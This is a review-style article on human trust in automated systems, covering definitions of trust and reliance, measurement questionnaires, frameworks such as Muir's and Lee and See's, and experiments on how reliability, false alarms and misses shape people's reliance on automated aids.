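# Trust in automated systems: how performance, transparency and user characteristics shape reliance on recommendations

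## What trust, reliance and calibration mean

Research on trust in automation is part of human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems. It examines people's attitudes towards machines that do part of a task for them, and how far those attitudes explain what people then do. In the 1970s, the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might affect how people deal with machines much as it affects how they deal with each other. Researchers have since studied trust in cockpits, factories and cars, and more recently in chatbot use.

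An ordinary commute illustrates most of the terms. A driver is on the usual motorway to work when the navigation system recommends the next exit because of a jam some kilometres ahead. The driver cannot see the jam and has perhaps half a minute to decide. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) discuss commutes like this in *Trust Us* and point out that a person can say they trust the system and still stay on the usual road.

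The navigation system is automation, which *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". The same review defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Here the outcome is uncertain because the jam may clear before the driver reaches it, and the driver has something to lose because the detour may make them late. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and consists of what it can do for this driver, on these roads, at this hour. A large part of trustworthiness is reliability, the share of recommendations that turn out correct.

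Acting on a machine's advice is a behaviour generally called dependence, which research on alarms divides into compliance and reliance. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) describe compliance as active, meaning that the person follows a recommendation or responds to an alarm. Reliance in this narrow sense is passive, meaning that the person carries on without stepping in when the system gives no alert. A driver complies by leaving the motorway when the system recommends it, and relies on the system by assuming the road is clear because it has shown no warning. Lee and See use "reliance" for both kinds of dependence.

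### Attitude or willingness

The other widely used definition comes from the study of workplaces. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. The trusting person expects the other to do something that matters to them, and accepts being vulnerable whether or not they can monitor or control the other. Being willing is not yet taking a risk, since a driver who is prepared to take the exit risks losing time only once they take it. Mayer and colleagues propose that people compare their trust with the risk they perceive in the situation, and act if the trust is greater.

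This definition fits machines awkwardly. Mayer and colleagues restrict it to trust in an identifiable party that the trusting person believes acts by choice. They argue that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. It is unclear whether a navigation system is more like a colleague or the weather. Lee and See avoid this problem by using "agent" for both people and automation, which they justify with evidence that people respond socially to computers. In one line of research, dominant people preferred software that phrased its advice as firm instructions, while submissive people preferred tentative wording.

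Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from cooperation and predictability, and these distinctions apply to in-car navigation. A delivery driver whose employer fines anyone for leaving the recommended route will cooperate by following every recommendation, without trusting any of them. A system that always picks the toll bridge is predictable, but that alone gives drivers no reason to depend on it.

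### From belief to behaviour

The two definitions pick out neighbouring steps in one process. Lee and See take the process from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein:

belief → attitude → intention → behaviour

A driver using a navigation system might believe that it found a faster way round four of the last five jams. Beliefs can also concern how the system works and what its designers built it for. The driver's attitude is an evaluation of those beliefs, involving both feeling and reasoning, and Lee and See treat trust as an attitude of this kind. The intention is the decision to take the next exit when the system recommends it, and the willingness that Mayer and colleagues describe is a form of intention. The behaviour is taking the exit, which is reliance in the broad sense.

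A driver who trusts a navigation system may still not take the turn it recommends. They may trust their own knowledge of the back roads more, entering a new destination may be more trouble than the saving is worth, or a lorry may be blocking the exit lane. Lee and See use the word "trust" only for the attitude because anyone who defines it as an intention or a behaviour risks counting the effects of workload or self-confidence as effects of trust.

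Wisniewski and colleagues accept the sequence but label it differently. They call the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and reserve "trust" for the intention, which they say results from weighing perceived trustworthiness against perceived risk. They define perceived risk to include every prospect that does not involve the system, such as the driver's hopes for the usual road. Lee and See would therefore say that a driver who praises the system but stays on the motorway trusts it without relying on it, while Wisniewski and colleagues would say that the driver thinks it trustworthy but does not trust it. This difference in terminology matters when comparing studies, because an experiment on "trust" may have measured either the attitude or the intention. Lee and See's usage is more common.

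### Misuse and disuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley introduced the standard terms for problems in the use of automation. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to stop monitoring a system or to make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, often caused by false alarms. Abuse is the automation of a function by designers and managers without due regard for how this affects the people who must work with it. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

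Lee and See give an example of misuse and one of disuse. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take over as it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Misuse and disuse are behaviours, and too much or too little trust is only one possible cause of them. An operator may also leave the automation running simply because they have too many other tasks to attend to.

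Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This standard is hard to meet for someone who cannot check the advice. Suppose the navigation system picks the faster road on 70 mornings out of 100, the driver alone would pick it on 60, and the driver cannot tell when the system is wrong. The driver's best policy is then to follow every recommendation, even though 30 of them will be wrong. Wisniewski and colleagues judge a decision by comparing the real prospects with and without the system, so for them the driver chose well on all 100 mornings. A researcher who scores each recommendation separately will record 30 cases of overreliance.

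### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use four terms to describe how well trust matches what a system can do. To illustrate the differences with invented figures, we can treat the driver's trust as the percentage of recommendations they expect to be right, although trust is an attitude that a percentage doesn't fully capture.

*Calibration* is the match between trust and trustworthiness. If the system is right 70% of the time and the driver expects 95%, the driver overtrusts it by 25 points and is prone to misuse. A driver who expects 40% undertrusts it by 30 points and is prone to disuse. Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", a word other authors reserve for active suspicion.

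*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose three navigation systems are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, and a driver's trust in them is 68, 70 and 72. The driver's average trust matches the systems' average capability, but trust varies by only 4 points while capability varies by 40, so the driver will treat the worst system much like the best. Conversely, a driver whose trust is 70, 80 and 90 in systems that are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time distinguishes them perfectly but overtrusts all three.

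*Functional specificity* is the degree to which a person's trust applies to particular functions or modes of a system rather than to the whole system. If a navigation system chooses the faster road 90% of the time but predicts the arrival time correctly only 50% of the time, a driver with a single trust level of 70 for the whole system undertrusts its routes by 20 points and overtrusts its arrival times by 20.

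*Temporal specificity* is how closely trust follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next. Suppose the system is right on 95% of ordinary mornings and 45% of mornings with sudden road closures. If closures affect one morning in five, the system is right 85% of the time overall. A driver whose trust stays at 85% trusts it 10 points too little on ordinary mornings and 40 points too much on mornings with closures, when the error does the most harm.

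Good calibration does not guarantee a good decision, and Wisniewski and colleagues object to definitions of appropriate trust that require only calibration. A driver may know that a system is right half the time but underestimate their own accuracy, believing it is 40% when it is 60%. They will then follow the system and do worse than they would have alone.

### How researchers measure trust

Trust is an attitude, so researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it. Kohn and colleagues found about thirty methods of doing this, which they sorted into self-report, behaviour and physiological signals. The most common are scales that researchers make up for a single study, often with one question such as "how much do you trust this system?". The most common questionnaire with a published source is a 12-item checklist that Jian, Bisantz and colleagues proposed in *Foundations for an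 Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998) and then published in a journal in 2000.

Jian and colleagues wanted to base their questions on evidence, because earlier questionnaires had followed each author's theory. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English first helped assemble 96 words connected with trust. Then 120 students rated how closely each word related to trust or to distrust. Finally, 30 people each compared all 435 pairs of 30 of the words. A cluster analysis grouped the words by similarity, and each group became an item. Five items are negative: the system is deceptive, it behaves in an underhanded way, its actions will do harm, and the user is suspicious of it or wary of it. The other seven concern confidence, security, integrity, dependability, reliability, trust and familiarity. Respondents rate each item from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").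 The items mix steps of the chain, since "the system is reliable" is a belief and "I am confident in the system" is an attitude.

In the word ratings, trust and distrust correlated at about −0.95, so Jian and colleagues treated them as two ends of one scale, though they wrote that the checklist still needed validation. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 1,485 US residents. Each watched a video of an automated car and one of a chatbot, with one machine performing well and the other failing badly. Checklist scores clearly reflected the difference, with average trust at 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one. But a single scale fit the responses poorly. A standard index of misfit, which should be below 0.06, was 0.157 for one factor and 0.103 for separate factors of trust and distrust, so two factors fit better but still exceeded the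 limit. The trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70.

The two correlations are less comparable than they look. The earlier one is between average ratings of words, so it describes what the words mean. The later one is between individual people's answers about a particular machine, where personal differences weaken any correlation. Scharowski and colleagues also concede that negatively worded items may group together just because of their wording. Their advice to average items 1 to 5 as distrust and items 6 to 12 as trust, without pooling them, is still sound because pooling loses information. For example, once the negative items are reversed, a newcomer who marks 2 on every item gets the same combined score, 3.67, as an experienced user who averages 5 on the trust items and 6.2 on the distrust items.

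Trust questionnaires either interrupt the task or come afterwards and depend on memory. Alone, they are also of little use for assessing calibration, because a trust score of 5 out of 7 can't be compared directly with a system's accuracy of 70%. Asking people to estimate the system's accuracy puts both on the same scale, but it measures a belief rather than trust.

Behaviour is easier to compare with the right answer than trust is. Researchers count how often people comply, check the system's output, take back control or hand over a task. A driver who already meant to take the exit the system recommends agrees with the system without relying on it, so some experimenters ask for a decision before showing the advice and count only the cases where the two conflict. Even then, behaviour reflects workload, risk and self-confidence as well as trust. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*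 (2026) notes that when two people decide to rely on a system, their behaviour will look the same even if one thinks highly of it and the other poorly.

Researchers have tried to measure trust continuously, without asking questions, by recording gaze, heart rate, brain activity and skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal. The review *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that lower skin conductance is linked to higher trust. But a calm driver may trust the system or may just see little risk, so Kohn and colleagues list skin conductance as a sign of both trust and perceived risk. Most of these methods also need special hardware, as *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020) notes, so researchers use them mostly in the laboratory.

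## The main frameworks of trust in automation

Researchers have built several frameworks to explain how people come to trust a machine and what that trust leads them to do. A driver who has just bought a car with an unfamiliar navigation system might trust it because of the leaflet in the glovebox, a colleague's recommendation, the first few routes or a general liking for gadgets. The frameworks differ in which of these influences they include, how they group them, and whether they order them.

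### Muir's model and the pasteurisation plant

Bonnie Muir published an early and influential framework in papers from 1987 and 1994, borrowing from research on trust between people. She adopted the sociologist Bernard Barber's idea that trust consists of expectations that the natural and moral order will persist, that others are competent in their roles, and that they will meet their responsibilities. She also took a sequence of stages from the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, who studied close relationships. Partners first find each other's behaviour predictable, then come to see each other as dependable people, and finally have faith that the relationship will survive situations they have never faced.

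Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, describes how Muir adapted the stages to machines. *Predictability* is the consistency of a machine's actions in a given situation. *Dependability* is how far a person can rely on the machine as a whole rather than on particular parts of it. *Faith* is the expectation that the machine will also perform in future situations for which the person has no evidence. The driver might notice that the system always suggests a detour when the delay exceeds ten minutes, conclude that the system as a whole is reliable, and expect it to work when it first snows. Each stage goes further beyond what the person has seen, and Muir expected trust in machines to develop in that order.

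Muir and Moray (1996) tested the model in *Trust in automation. Part II*, using a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. A pump moved raw milk from a vat through a heater, and operators had to bring as much of it as possible to the right temperature. They controlled the heater by hand, but could set the pump rate themselves or leave it to an automatic controller. In some sessions the pump ran at exactly the requested rate, and in others it had a constant or random error. The display of the pump rate could also be accurate or have either type of error. Operators rated the pump's predictability, its dependability, their faith in it and their overall trust.

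Muir and Moray then examined which rating best predicted overall trust at successive points in the experiment. Faith was the best predictor at first, then dependability and finally predictability, the reverse of the order Muir had expected. The early result means that differences in trust matched differences in faith more closely than differences in the other two ratings. It doesn't show that operators began with a great deal of faith in the pump.

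Muir and Moray found that competence mattered most among Barber's expectations. Any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered trust, even one with no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component. Operators used automation they trusted and monitored it less.

### Attempts to repeat the result

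Jieun Lee reprogrammed the plant and repeated the experiment with 12 male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, leaving out three whose plants crashed. Lee expected faith to come first again, but dependability was the best predictor of trust at all four points in the experiment. When the students first used the automatic pump, dependability accounted for 90% of the variation in overall trust, faith for 45% and predictability for 42%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap. FORRT, which keeps an atlas of replications, lists a 2021 paper by Lee and colleagues as a failed replication of the original study.

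In a second experiment, six women and six men studying engineering ran the plant, and Jieun Lee excluded two of them after crashes. Dependability best predicted trust at three of the four points, and faith best predicted it at the end of training. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes two experiments, the second also with engineering students. Dependability again predicted trust best at first, and predictability and faith became important later. Lee's analysis of the engineering students draws partly on the work of Long and colleagues, so the two publications may describe some of the same people.

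These results count against both the order Muir predicted and the order she and Moray found. They are weaker evidence that trust generally begins with dependability. According to Jieun Lee, the original sample was six male students, and the two replications in the thesis had nine and ten participants. In groups this small, one or two unusual operators can change which of several overlapping ratings ranks highest. The wording of the dependability question may also matter, because asking how far operators could "count on the pump to do its job" is close to asking whether they trusted it.

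Muir and Moray's operators also left the pump on automatic for less of the time, about 12% compared with 64% and 27% in the two replications. Jieun Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation since the 1980s, and that students who found the task difficult preferred to leave the pump to the controller.

Such habits may affect what trust depends on. In the first replication, responsibility predicted trust better than competence in eight of the nine combinations of pump and display error. Competence meant delivering the requested flow, and responsibility meant maintaining the volume of milk, which was the pump's job in the plant. But competence was the better predictor among the three students who always worked the pump by hand. People who set the rate themselves may notice whether the pump delivers that rate, while people who leave it on automatic may notice whether the plant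 keeps running.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See describe three factors that closely resemble Muir's stages, but treat them as kinds of information about a machine. *Performance* is what the automation does, including its past record. *Process* is how it works, especially whether its algorithms suit the situation and make sense to the user. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether the person is using it as the designers intended.

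Lee and See's three bases of trust in automation (performance, process and purpose) correspond roughly to the qualities that Mayer and colleagues look for in a trustworthy person: ability, integrity and benevolence. Benevolence is the hardest to apply to a machine, because a machine has no intentions of its own. Lee and See therefore refer to the intentions of its designers, but note that people may attribute motives to the machine itself, especially if it speaks.

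For the driver, the system's record of seven good detours out of ten would be information about performance. Its use of other drivers' phones to estimate traffic speeds would be about process. Its makers' goal, whether to get each driver home as fast as possible or to spread traffic across the city, would be about purpose.

People also infer one kind of information from another. If detours fail mainly on country lanes, the driver may guess that the system gets data from too few phones there to measure the traffic. A driver who learns that the city commissioned the system to relieve a crowded bridge may expect some detours to suit the city better than the driver. Lee and See argue that trust suffers when these inferences conflict with each other or with what the person sees. They also expect trust to be more stable when it has several bases rather than one. A driver who knows only the system's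 record may give up on it after two bad mornings, while one who also knows that it lacks data for a newly opened road can attribute two bad mornings there to the missing data.

If the bases of trust are kinds of information, their order depends on what a person learns first. Lee and See therefore suggest that faith came first in the original experiment because the operators had read what the automation was for before they had much experience with it. The replications do not fit this explanation well, because the students at Tsukuba also received a detailed manual and their trust did not begin with faith. The students may have already had different knowledge of automation. But if any kind of prior knowledge can account for the order, the explanation is hard to test unless researchers measure or control that knowledge.

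Some evidence suggests that people distinguish between the bases. In a 1992 experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray, also with a simulated pasteurisation plant, changes in the system's performance affected ratings of performance more than ratings of process or purpose. The boundaries are still blurred. Lee and See include predictability in their definition of performance, but place it under process when they classify the terms used in a 1967 study.

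### Reasoning, comparison and feeling

Lee and See describe three routes by which the same information can affect trust. On the *analytic* route, a person reasons from evidence, for example by counting a navigation system's successful detours and estimating the chance that the next one will work. On the *analogical* route, the person judges by category, rule or reputation, as when a driver trusts a new system because the same company makes a good map for phones. On the *affective* route, trust changes with the feelings that arise when a machine meets or violates expectations. A driver whom the system has led into a dead end may feel uneasy about the next detour, even if they know that the system's overall record is good.

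A system's reputation can outweigh a person's experience with it. People respond more slowly to warnings after a run of false alarms, but in an experiment that Lee and See describe, gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect. Lee and See also warn that trust based on categories may collapse in abnormal conditions, because the expectations people draw from a category cover only ordinary use.

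Much of Lee and See's case for the role of feeling in trust comes from studies of gambling. Healthy players' skin conductance rose after a large loss. It later rose before risky choices too, and the players began to avoid these choices before they had explicitly recognised them as risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex could still reason, but they did not react to losses in this way and played much worse. Lee and See conclude that feeling is central to trust and that it influences reasoning more than reasoning influences feeling.

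The evidence from gamblers is indirect because they were not deciding whether to rely on a machine. A more relevant interview, from an industrial plant, describes a boiler operator who used to judge how the boiler was running from its sounds and smells and the colour of the fire, and who felt uncomfortable when computerised control took these away. The interview shows that someone can become uneasy about automation without having seen it fail, although it can't show how common this is.

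### Why an unused system cannot earn trust

Lee and See turn the chain from belief to behaviour into a loop, because relying on automation gives people new information about it:

information → belief → trust → intention → reliance → new information

Other factors affect each step. The automation's reputation and the design of its display affect what people believe about it. People who trust the automation may still not rely on it because of their workload, self-confidence or lack of time. Weather and maintenance affect how well the automation performs, and its performance gives people new information if they can observe it.

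People often can't tell how well an automated system performs unless they use it. Suppose two drivers follow a navigation system's detours only when their trust in the system is higher than their confidence in their usual motorway route, which is 50 out of 100 for both. One starts with a trust of 52 and the other with 48. The system is right seven times out of ten. The first driver follows the detours, sees the results, and after two weeks has a trust of 70. The second stays on the motorway and never finds out how long the detours would have taken, so their trust remains at 48. The gap between them has grown from 4 points to 22, although both had the same system.

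The figures are invented, but Lee and See propose this mechanism to explain why some operators end up with fully automatic control and others with fully manual control. Its strength should depend on the type of automation. An operator who runs a pump by hand can't watch the automatic controller do the job. But people who don't rely on a display that highlights possible targets can still see it and compare it with what they see for themselves. A navigation system falls in between, because drivers see every recommendation but learn the outcome only of those they follow.

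The loop can also keep trust too high, because people check automation less often when they trust it highly and so may miss occasional faults. A driver who has stopped comparing arrival times may not notice that the detours have become slower since the last update.

### Three layers of trust

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also titled *Trust in automation*, examine why trust varies. They collected 127 studies from 101 papers published between January 2002 and June 2013. Each study was an experiment in which people worked with an automated system towards a goal and researchers related trust, or trust-related behaviour, to another variable. Hoff and Bashir sorted the influences on trust into three layers.

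*Dispositional trust* is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which may vary with culture, age, gender and personality. *Situational trust* depends on external circumstances, such as workload and risk, and internal ones, such as mood and self-confidence. *Learned trust* comes from knowledge of the system. Initial learned trust is based on what people know before they use the system, including its reputation and their experience of similar ones. Dynamic learned trust changes during use, as people see how the system performs. Design features such as appearance and transparency affect how they perceive that performance.

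Most of the information that Lee and See divide into performance, process and purpose would belong to learned trust in Hoff and Bashir's model. Hoff and Bashir cover the machine in less detail and the person and the situation in more. They also identify conditions that change how strongly trust affects reliance.

The layers partly overlap. Jieun Lee points out that people's disposition also shapes how dependable a system seems once they are using it. After the same late arrival, one driver may therefore blame the system while another blames bad luck.

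### How large the influences are

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to estimate the average size of an effect. In 2011, Peter Hancock and colleagues conducted one on trust in robots, sorting the influences on trust into human, robot and environmental factors. Schaefer, Chen and Hancock (2016) extended this work to automation in general in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*. They used 164 comparisons between groups or conditions from 30 studies, and 63 correlations from 16 studies.

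| Factors | Average difference in trust (standard deviations) | Average correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|
| All factors | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Human | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Automation | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Environment | too few results | too few results |

If trust ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 on a seven-point scale, the overall difference of 0.48 standard deviations is a little over half a point. Squaring the correlations shows that automation factors account for about 17% of the variation in trust and human factors for about 3%. The two kinds of factor have almost equal effects in the comparisons, but automation factors have a much stronger correlation with trust. This may be because the two sets of studies examined different human factors. The missing environmental figures reflect a lack of studies, so they don't show that surroundings are unimportant.

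These averages are a poor guide to the effect of any single factor, because each one combines factors that may work differently. The size of an effect also depends partly on what the experimenters chose to compare. Comparing navigation systems that are right 60% and 95% of the time will probably show a larger difference in trust than comparing systems that are right 80% and 85% of the time, and neither result gives the effect of reliability in general.

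Kaplan, Kessler, Brill and colleagues (2021) conducted a meta-analysis of 65 articles on trust in artificial intelligence and found that human factors, AI factors and context all predicted trust. The significant factors included the AI's reliability and human likeness, and some had no bearing on its performance. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that designers can use such findings to raise or lower trust as needed. This also calls for caution, because a friendlier voice might make drivers trust a navigation system more without improving its routes. The added trust would improve calibration among drivers who had trusted the system too little but worsen it among those who already trusted it too much.

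The number of frameworks has become a problem for research. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, complain that separate subfields use different names for similar ideas. They mapped the terms of well-tested questionnaires onto one another and combined the statistical models built from them, and they argue that a common structure of trust is emerging. Their results could make studies easier to compare. But many questionnaires are partly based on the same few frameworks, and similar questions tend to produce similar factors, so agreement between questionnaires is only limited evidence that people's trust has this structure.

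Recent work on AI raises the separate question of whether the frameworks cover the right kind of relationship. *Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 article in *Ergonomics in Design*, argues that researchers often examine trust in AI too narrowly and should make more use of naturalistic methods. *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis of 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people, distinguishes between AI as a tool and AI as an agent that can decide and interact partly on its own. The meta-analysis concerns acceptance rather than trust, but its distinction is relevant to Lee and See's idea of purpose. The driver can judge a route planner mostly by its routes, but when an assistant also books a garage and pays for parking, it matters more whose interests its makers had in mind.

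The people in the studies have changed too. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak et al., 2017) notes that automation was once used mainly by highly trained people in settings such as aircraft and process plants, but is now in cameras, banking and ordinary cars. It warns that earlier findings may not carry over to consumer technology. New car owners, for example, get no training like the sessions the pasteurisation operators had to complete.

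### Where the frameworks disagree

Suppose the driver has read the leaflet and heard a colleague praise the system, and is late for a meeting when it recommends leaving the motorway. All the frameworks can include these facts, but not all of them predict what the driver will do.

In Hoff and Bashir's framework, the driver's liking for gadgets is dispositional, being late is situational, and the leaflet and the colleague contribute to initial learned trust. These layers have no fixed weights, so they don't by themselves determine whether the driver will take the exit. They do imply that if the driver switched to another make of car, a general tendency to trust automation should carry over, while trust learned from this system's record should carry over only as far as the new system seems similar. The meta-analyses provide average weights, but only for broad groups of factors, and they can't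 show how a recommendation and a missed meeting combine in one decision.

The disagreement over which basis of trust comes first is easier to test. Researchers could give half of a group of new owners a leaflet on why the makers built the system, and show the other half the results of ten past recommendations. Muir's original model implies that predictability would best predict early trust in both groups, the order she and Moray found implies that faith would, and the replications suggest dependability. Lee and See would expect the groups to differ, with trust depending more on purpose among those who read the leaflet and more on performance among those who saw the results. The questions would have to measure each basis separately from overall trust, which the pasteurisation questionnaire did not clearly do.

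If the system told drivers each evening how long the detours they had ignored would have taken, those who started with slightly too little trust could learn about its performance without relying on it. The loop in Lee and See's account also implies that the gap between the drivers with 52 and 48 points should then grow less, or close. A model that only lists the influences on trust would be compatible with the feedback having this effect or not.

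## How reliability and kinds of error change trust and use

Performance is the easiest basis of trust to measure, usually as reliability. But for a system that raises alarms, a single reliability figure combines false alarms and missed events, which people react to differently.

### What one accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose an automated system in a factory inspects 1,000 containers, 50 of which are faulty. It raises an alarm for 90% of the faulty containers and for 10% of the good ones. *Signal detection theory*, a mathematical treatment of decisions under uncertainty, names each of the four possible outcomes.

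| | Faulty container | Good container | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 hits | 95 false alarms | 140 |
| Silence | 5 misses | 855 correct rejections | 860 |

The system is right about 900 of the 1,000 containers, so its accuracy is 90%. But only 45 of its 140 alarms are right (a positive predictive value of 32%), while it is right about 855 of the 860 containers it doesn't flag (a negative predictive value of 99.4%). A worker who hears an alarm should therefore expect it to be false, but can nearly always let a container pass when there is no alarm. A system that never raised an alarm would be useless, yet its accuracy would be higher, at 95%.

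The value of an alarm also depends on how common faults are. If 500 of the 1,000 containers were faulty, the same system would produce 450 hits and 50 false alarms, so 90% of its alarms would be correct.

Designers can also change the balance of errors by moving the threshold at which the system raises an alarm. With a stricter threshold, it might catch 70% of the faulty containers and raise false alarms for 2% of the good ones. About 65% of its alarms would then be right, and its accuracy would rise to 96.6%. But it would miss 15 faulty containers instead of 5.

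The stricter system is no better at telling faulty containers from good ones. Signal detection theory calls this ability sensitivity and measures it separately from the threshold, as d′. A detector with a d′ of 0 does no better than chance. If misses and false alarms occur at equal rates, a detector with a d′ of 2 is right about 84% of the time, and one with a d′ of 3 about 93% of the time.

### Where an aid stops helping

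In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon looked for the reliability at which an imperfect warning aid stops improving performance. According to Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), they used 35 data points from 20 studies to compare people's performance with and without an aid. People with an aid performed worse as its reliability fell. At a reliability of about 0.70, they did only as well as people without one, and below that they did worse.

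The figure of 0.70 is an average, and reliability accounted for 41% of the variation in the results. Some of the rest probably came from differences in how well people do alone. A worker who is right 55% of the time would do better by following an aid that is right 65% of the time, but even an aid that is right 85% of the time has little to offer a worker who is right 95% of the time.

The kind of error matters too. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested two aids that were both 60% reliable. People whose aid gave false alarms detected faults less well than people without an aid, while those whose aid missed faults did not clearly differ from people without one.

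A poor aid does harm only when people rely on it, since anyone who ignored it would do as well as before. The crossover therefore depends on how people use the aid as well as on how much information it provides. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, note that people may keep depending on an aid when they would do better to ignore it.

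People also make poor use of good aids. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants had an aid with a d′ of 3 that also gave an estimate of its certainty. Their results were close to those of the least efficient methods of combining two judgements, whereas pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently. Schuler describes another experiment in which the aids were between 60% and 96% reliable, and people used the weaker ones more efficiently.

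### Following or checking

Schuler also meta-analyzed how reliability affects what people do, rather than how well they perform, across 22 studies in which people used an imperfect warning aid while doing another task. Where the studies allowed it, Schuler separated *blind* compliance and reliance, in which a person follows the aid without checking, from cases in which the person looked at the evidence first.

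When the share of alarms that were right was 10 percentage points higher, blind compliance (following an alarm without checking it) was about 7 points higher and checking was about 5 points lower. When the share of silences that were right was 10 points higher, blind reliance (trusting a silence without checking) was about 9 points higher and checking was about 9 points lower. Blind compliance became more common than checking once about 70% of alarms were right, and blind reliance did so once about 60% of silences were right.

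Schuler notes that this is close to the earlier crossover of 0.70 and suggests that people check at roughly the right times. However, the earlier figure is the overall reliability at which an aid starts to improve performance, while Schuler's is the share of correct alarms at which two behaviours are equally common. Neither figure includes the time and effort of checking, which should affect when checking is worthwhile. The data on checking come from only three publications for alarms and two for silences.

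Studies that record only whether a person's final answer agreed with the aid are harder to interpret, because agreement can rise with reliability even when the person ignores the aid. Suppose a worker inspects every container without using the aid and is right 95% of the time. If the worker's errors are unrelated to the aid's, the worker will agree with a 90% reliable aid in 86% of cases and with a 60% reliable one in 59%.

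### False alarms and misses

The researcher Joachim Meyer proposed that false alarms and misses affect different behaviours. False alarms should reduce compliance, meaning acting on an alarm, because they make alarms less dependable. Misses should reduce reliance in the narrow sense, meaning taking no action while the system is silent, because they are the main reason silence can be wrong.

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, tested this with a simulated drone. Participants flew it through a series of mission legs while searching for targets and watching gauges for system failures. According to Schuler, some had no aid for the gauges, some had a perfect aid, and others had one that was 67% reliable. The unreliable aids handled ten failures correctly and made either five false alarms or five misses. Participants performed worse on the gauges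 when the aid gave false alarms, and worse on the other tasks when it missed failures, much as Meyer's proposal implies.

But Dixon and colleagues later wrote that the false alarms in this experiment also seemed to reduce reliance, though the measures were too weak to establish it. They describe a similar hint in an eye-tracking study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Frequent false alarms led pilots to spend more time looking at the gauges. According to Meyer's account, only misses should have this effect.

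In an experiment published in 2007, Dixon and colleagues had 32 students use a joystick to follow a moving target while watching for faults on a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. A fault occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One of four groups had no aid, and the others had an aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The aid prone to false alarms caught every fault but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The aid prone to misses caught only 8 faults but never sounded falsely. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

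Misses had the predicted effect. Students with the miss-prone aid tracked the target less well than those with a perfect aid, but responded to true alarms just as fast, in 0.37 seconds compared with 0.41. False alarms slowed the response to true alarms to 1.69 seconds, as predicted. But even before an alarm sounded, students with this aid tracked the target worse than students with no aid. They could have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded, because this aid never missed a fault, so false alarms had reduced reliance as well as compliance.

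Dixon and colleagues suggest that frequent alarms may have disrupted the tracking, or that false alarms are so noticeable that they lower trust in the whole aid. The students may also have looked at the gauge early to be ready for the alarm. This would have made some sense, because the aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always within the first 12 seconds. But if they did, it did not help, since they still responded more slowly.

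Wickens and Colcombe obtained a very different result. Two groups of 12 student pilots kept a cursor inside a rectangle while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. The automated aid was about 75% reliable for both groups. For every 80 aircraft, it made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in the first group, and 16 false alarms and 4 misses in the second. The second group detected conflicts much better, with a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89, and their tracking error was about a tenth lower.

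Some of the pilots who received more false alarms responded up to a second later, which may have helped them because converging aircraft became easier to judge. The second group's aid was also slightly more sensitive. Wickens and Colcombe doubt that this explains such a large improvement, which they describe as partly unexplained.

Predictive values help reconcile the two experiments. In the basic version of the pilots' alert, 78% of alarms and 71% of silences were right for the first group, compared with 72% and 82% for the second. The second group could rely much more on silence, and its alarms were only slightly less credible. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, only 56% of the alarms from the aid prone to false alarms were right. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to systems that look for rare events, where most alarms may be false.

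A more recent experiment tested whether false alarms do more harm than misses because people notice them more. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, had 68 people monitor drones with a collision-avoidance aid, and made false alarms and misses equally noticeable. According to the slides for Yamani (2025), *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, one aid was perfect and three were 70% reliable. Of those three, one was prone to false alarms and another to misses. Both kinds of error lowered trust by similar amounts. People complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the one prone to false alarms.

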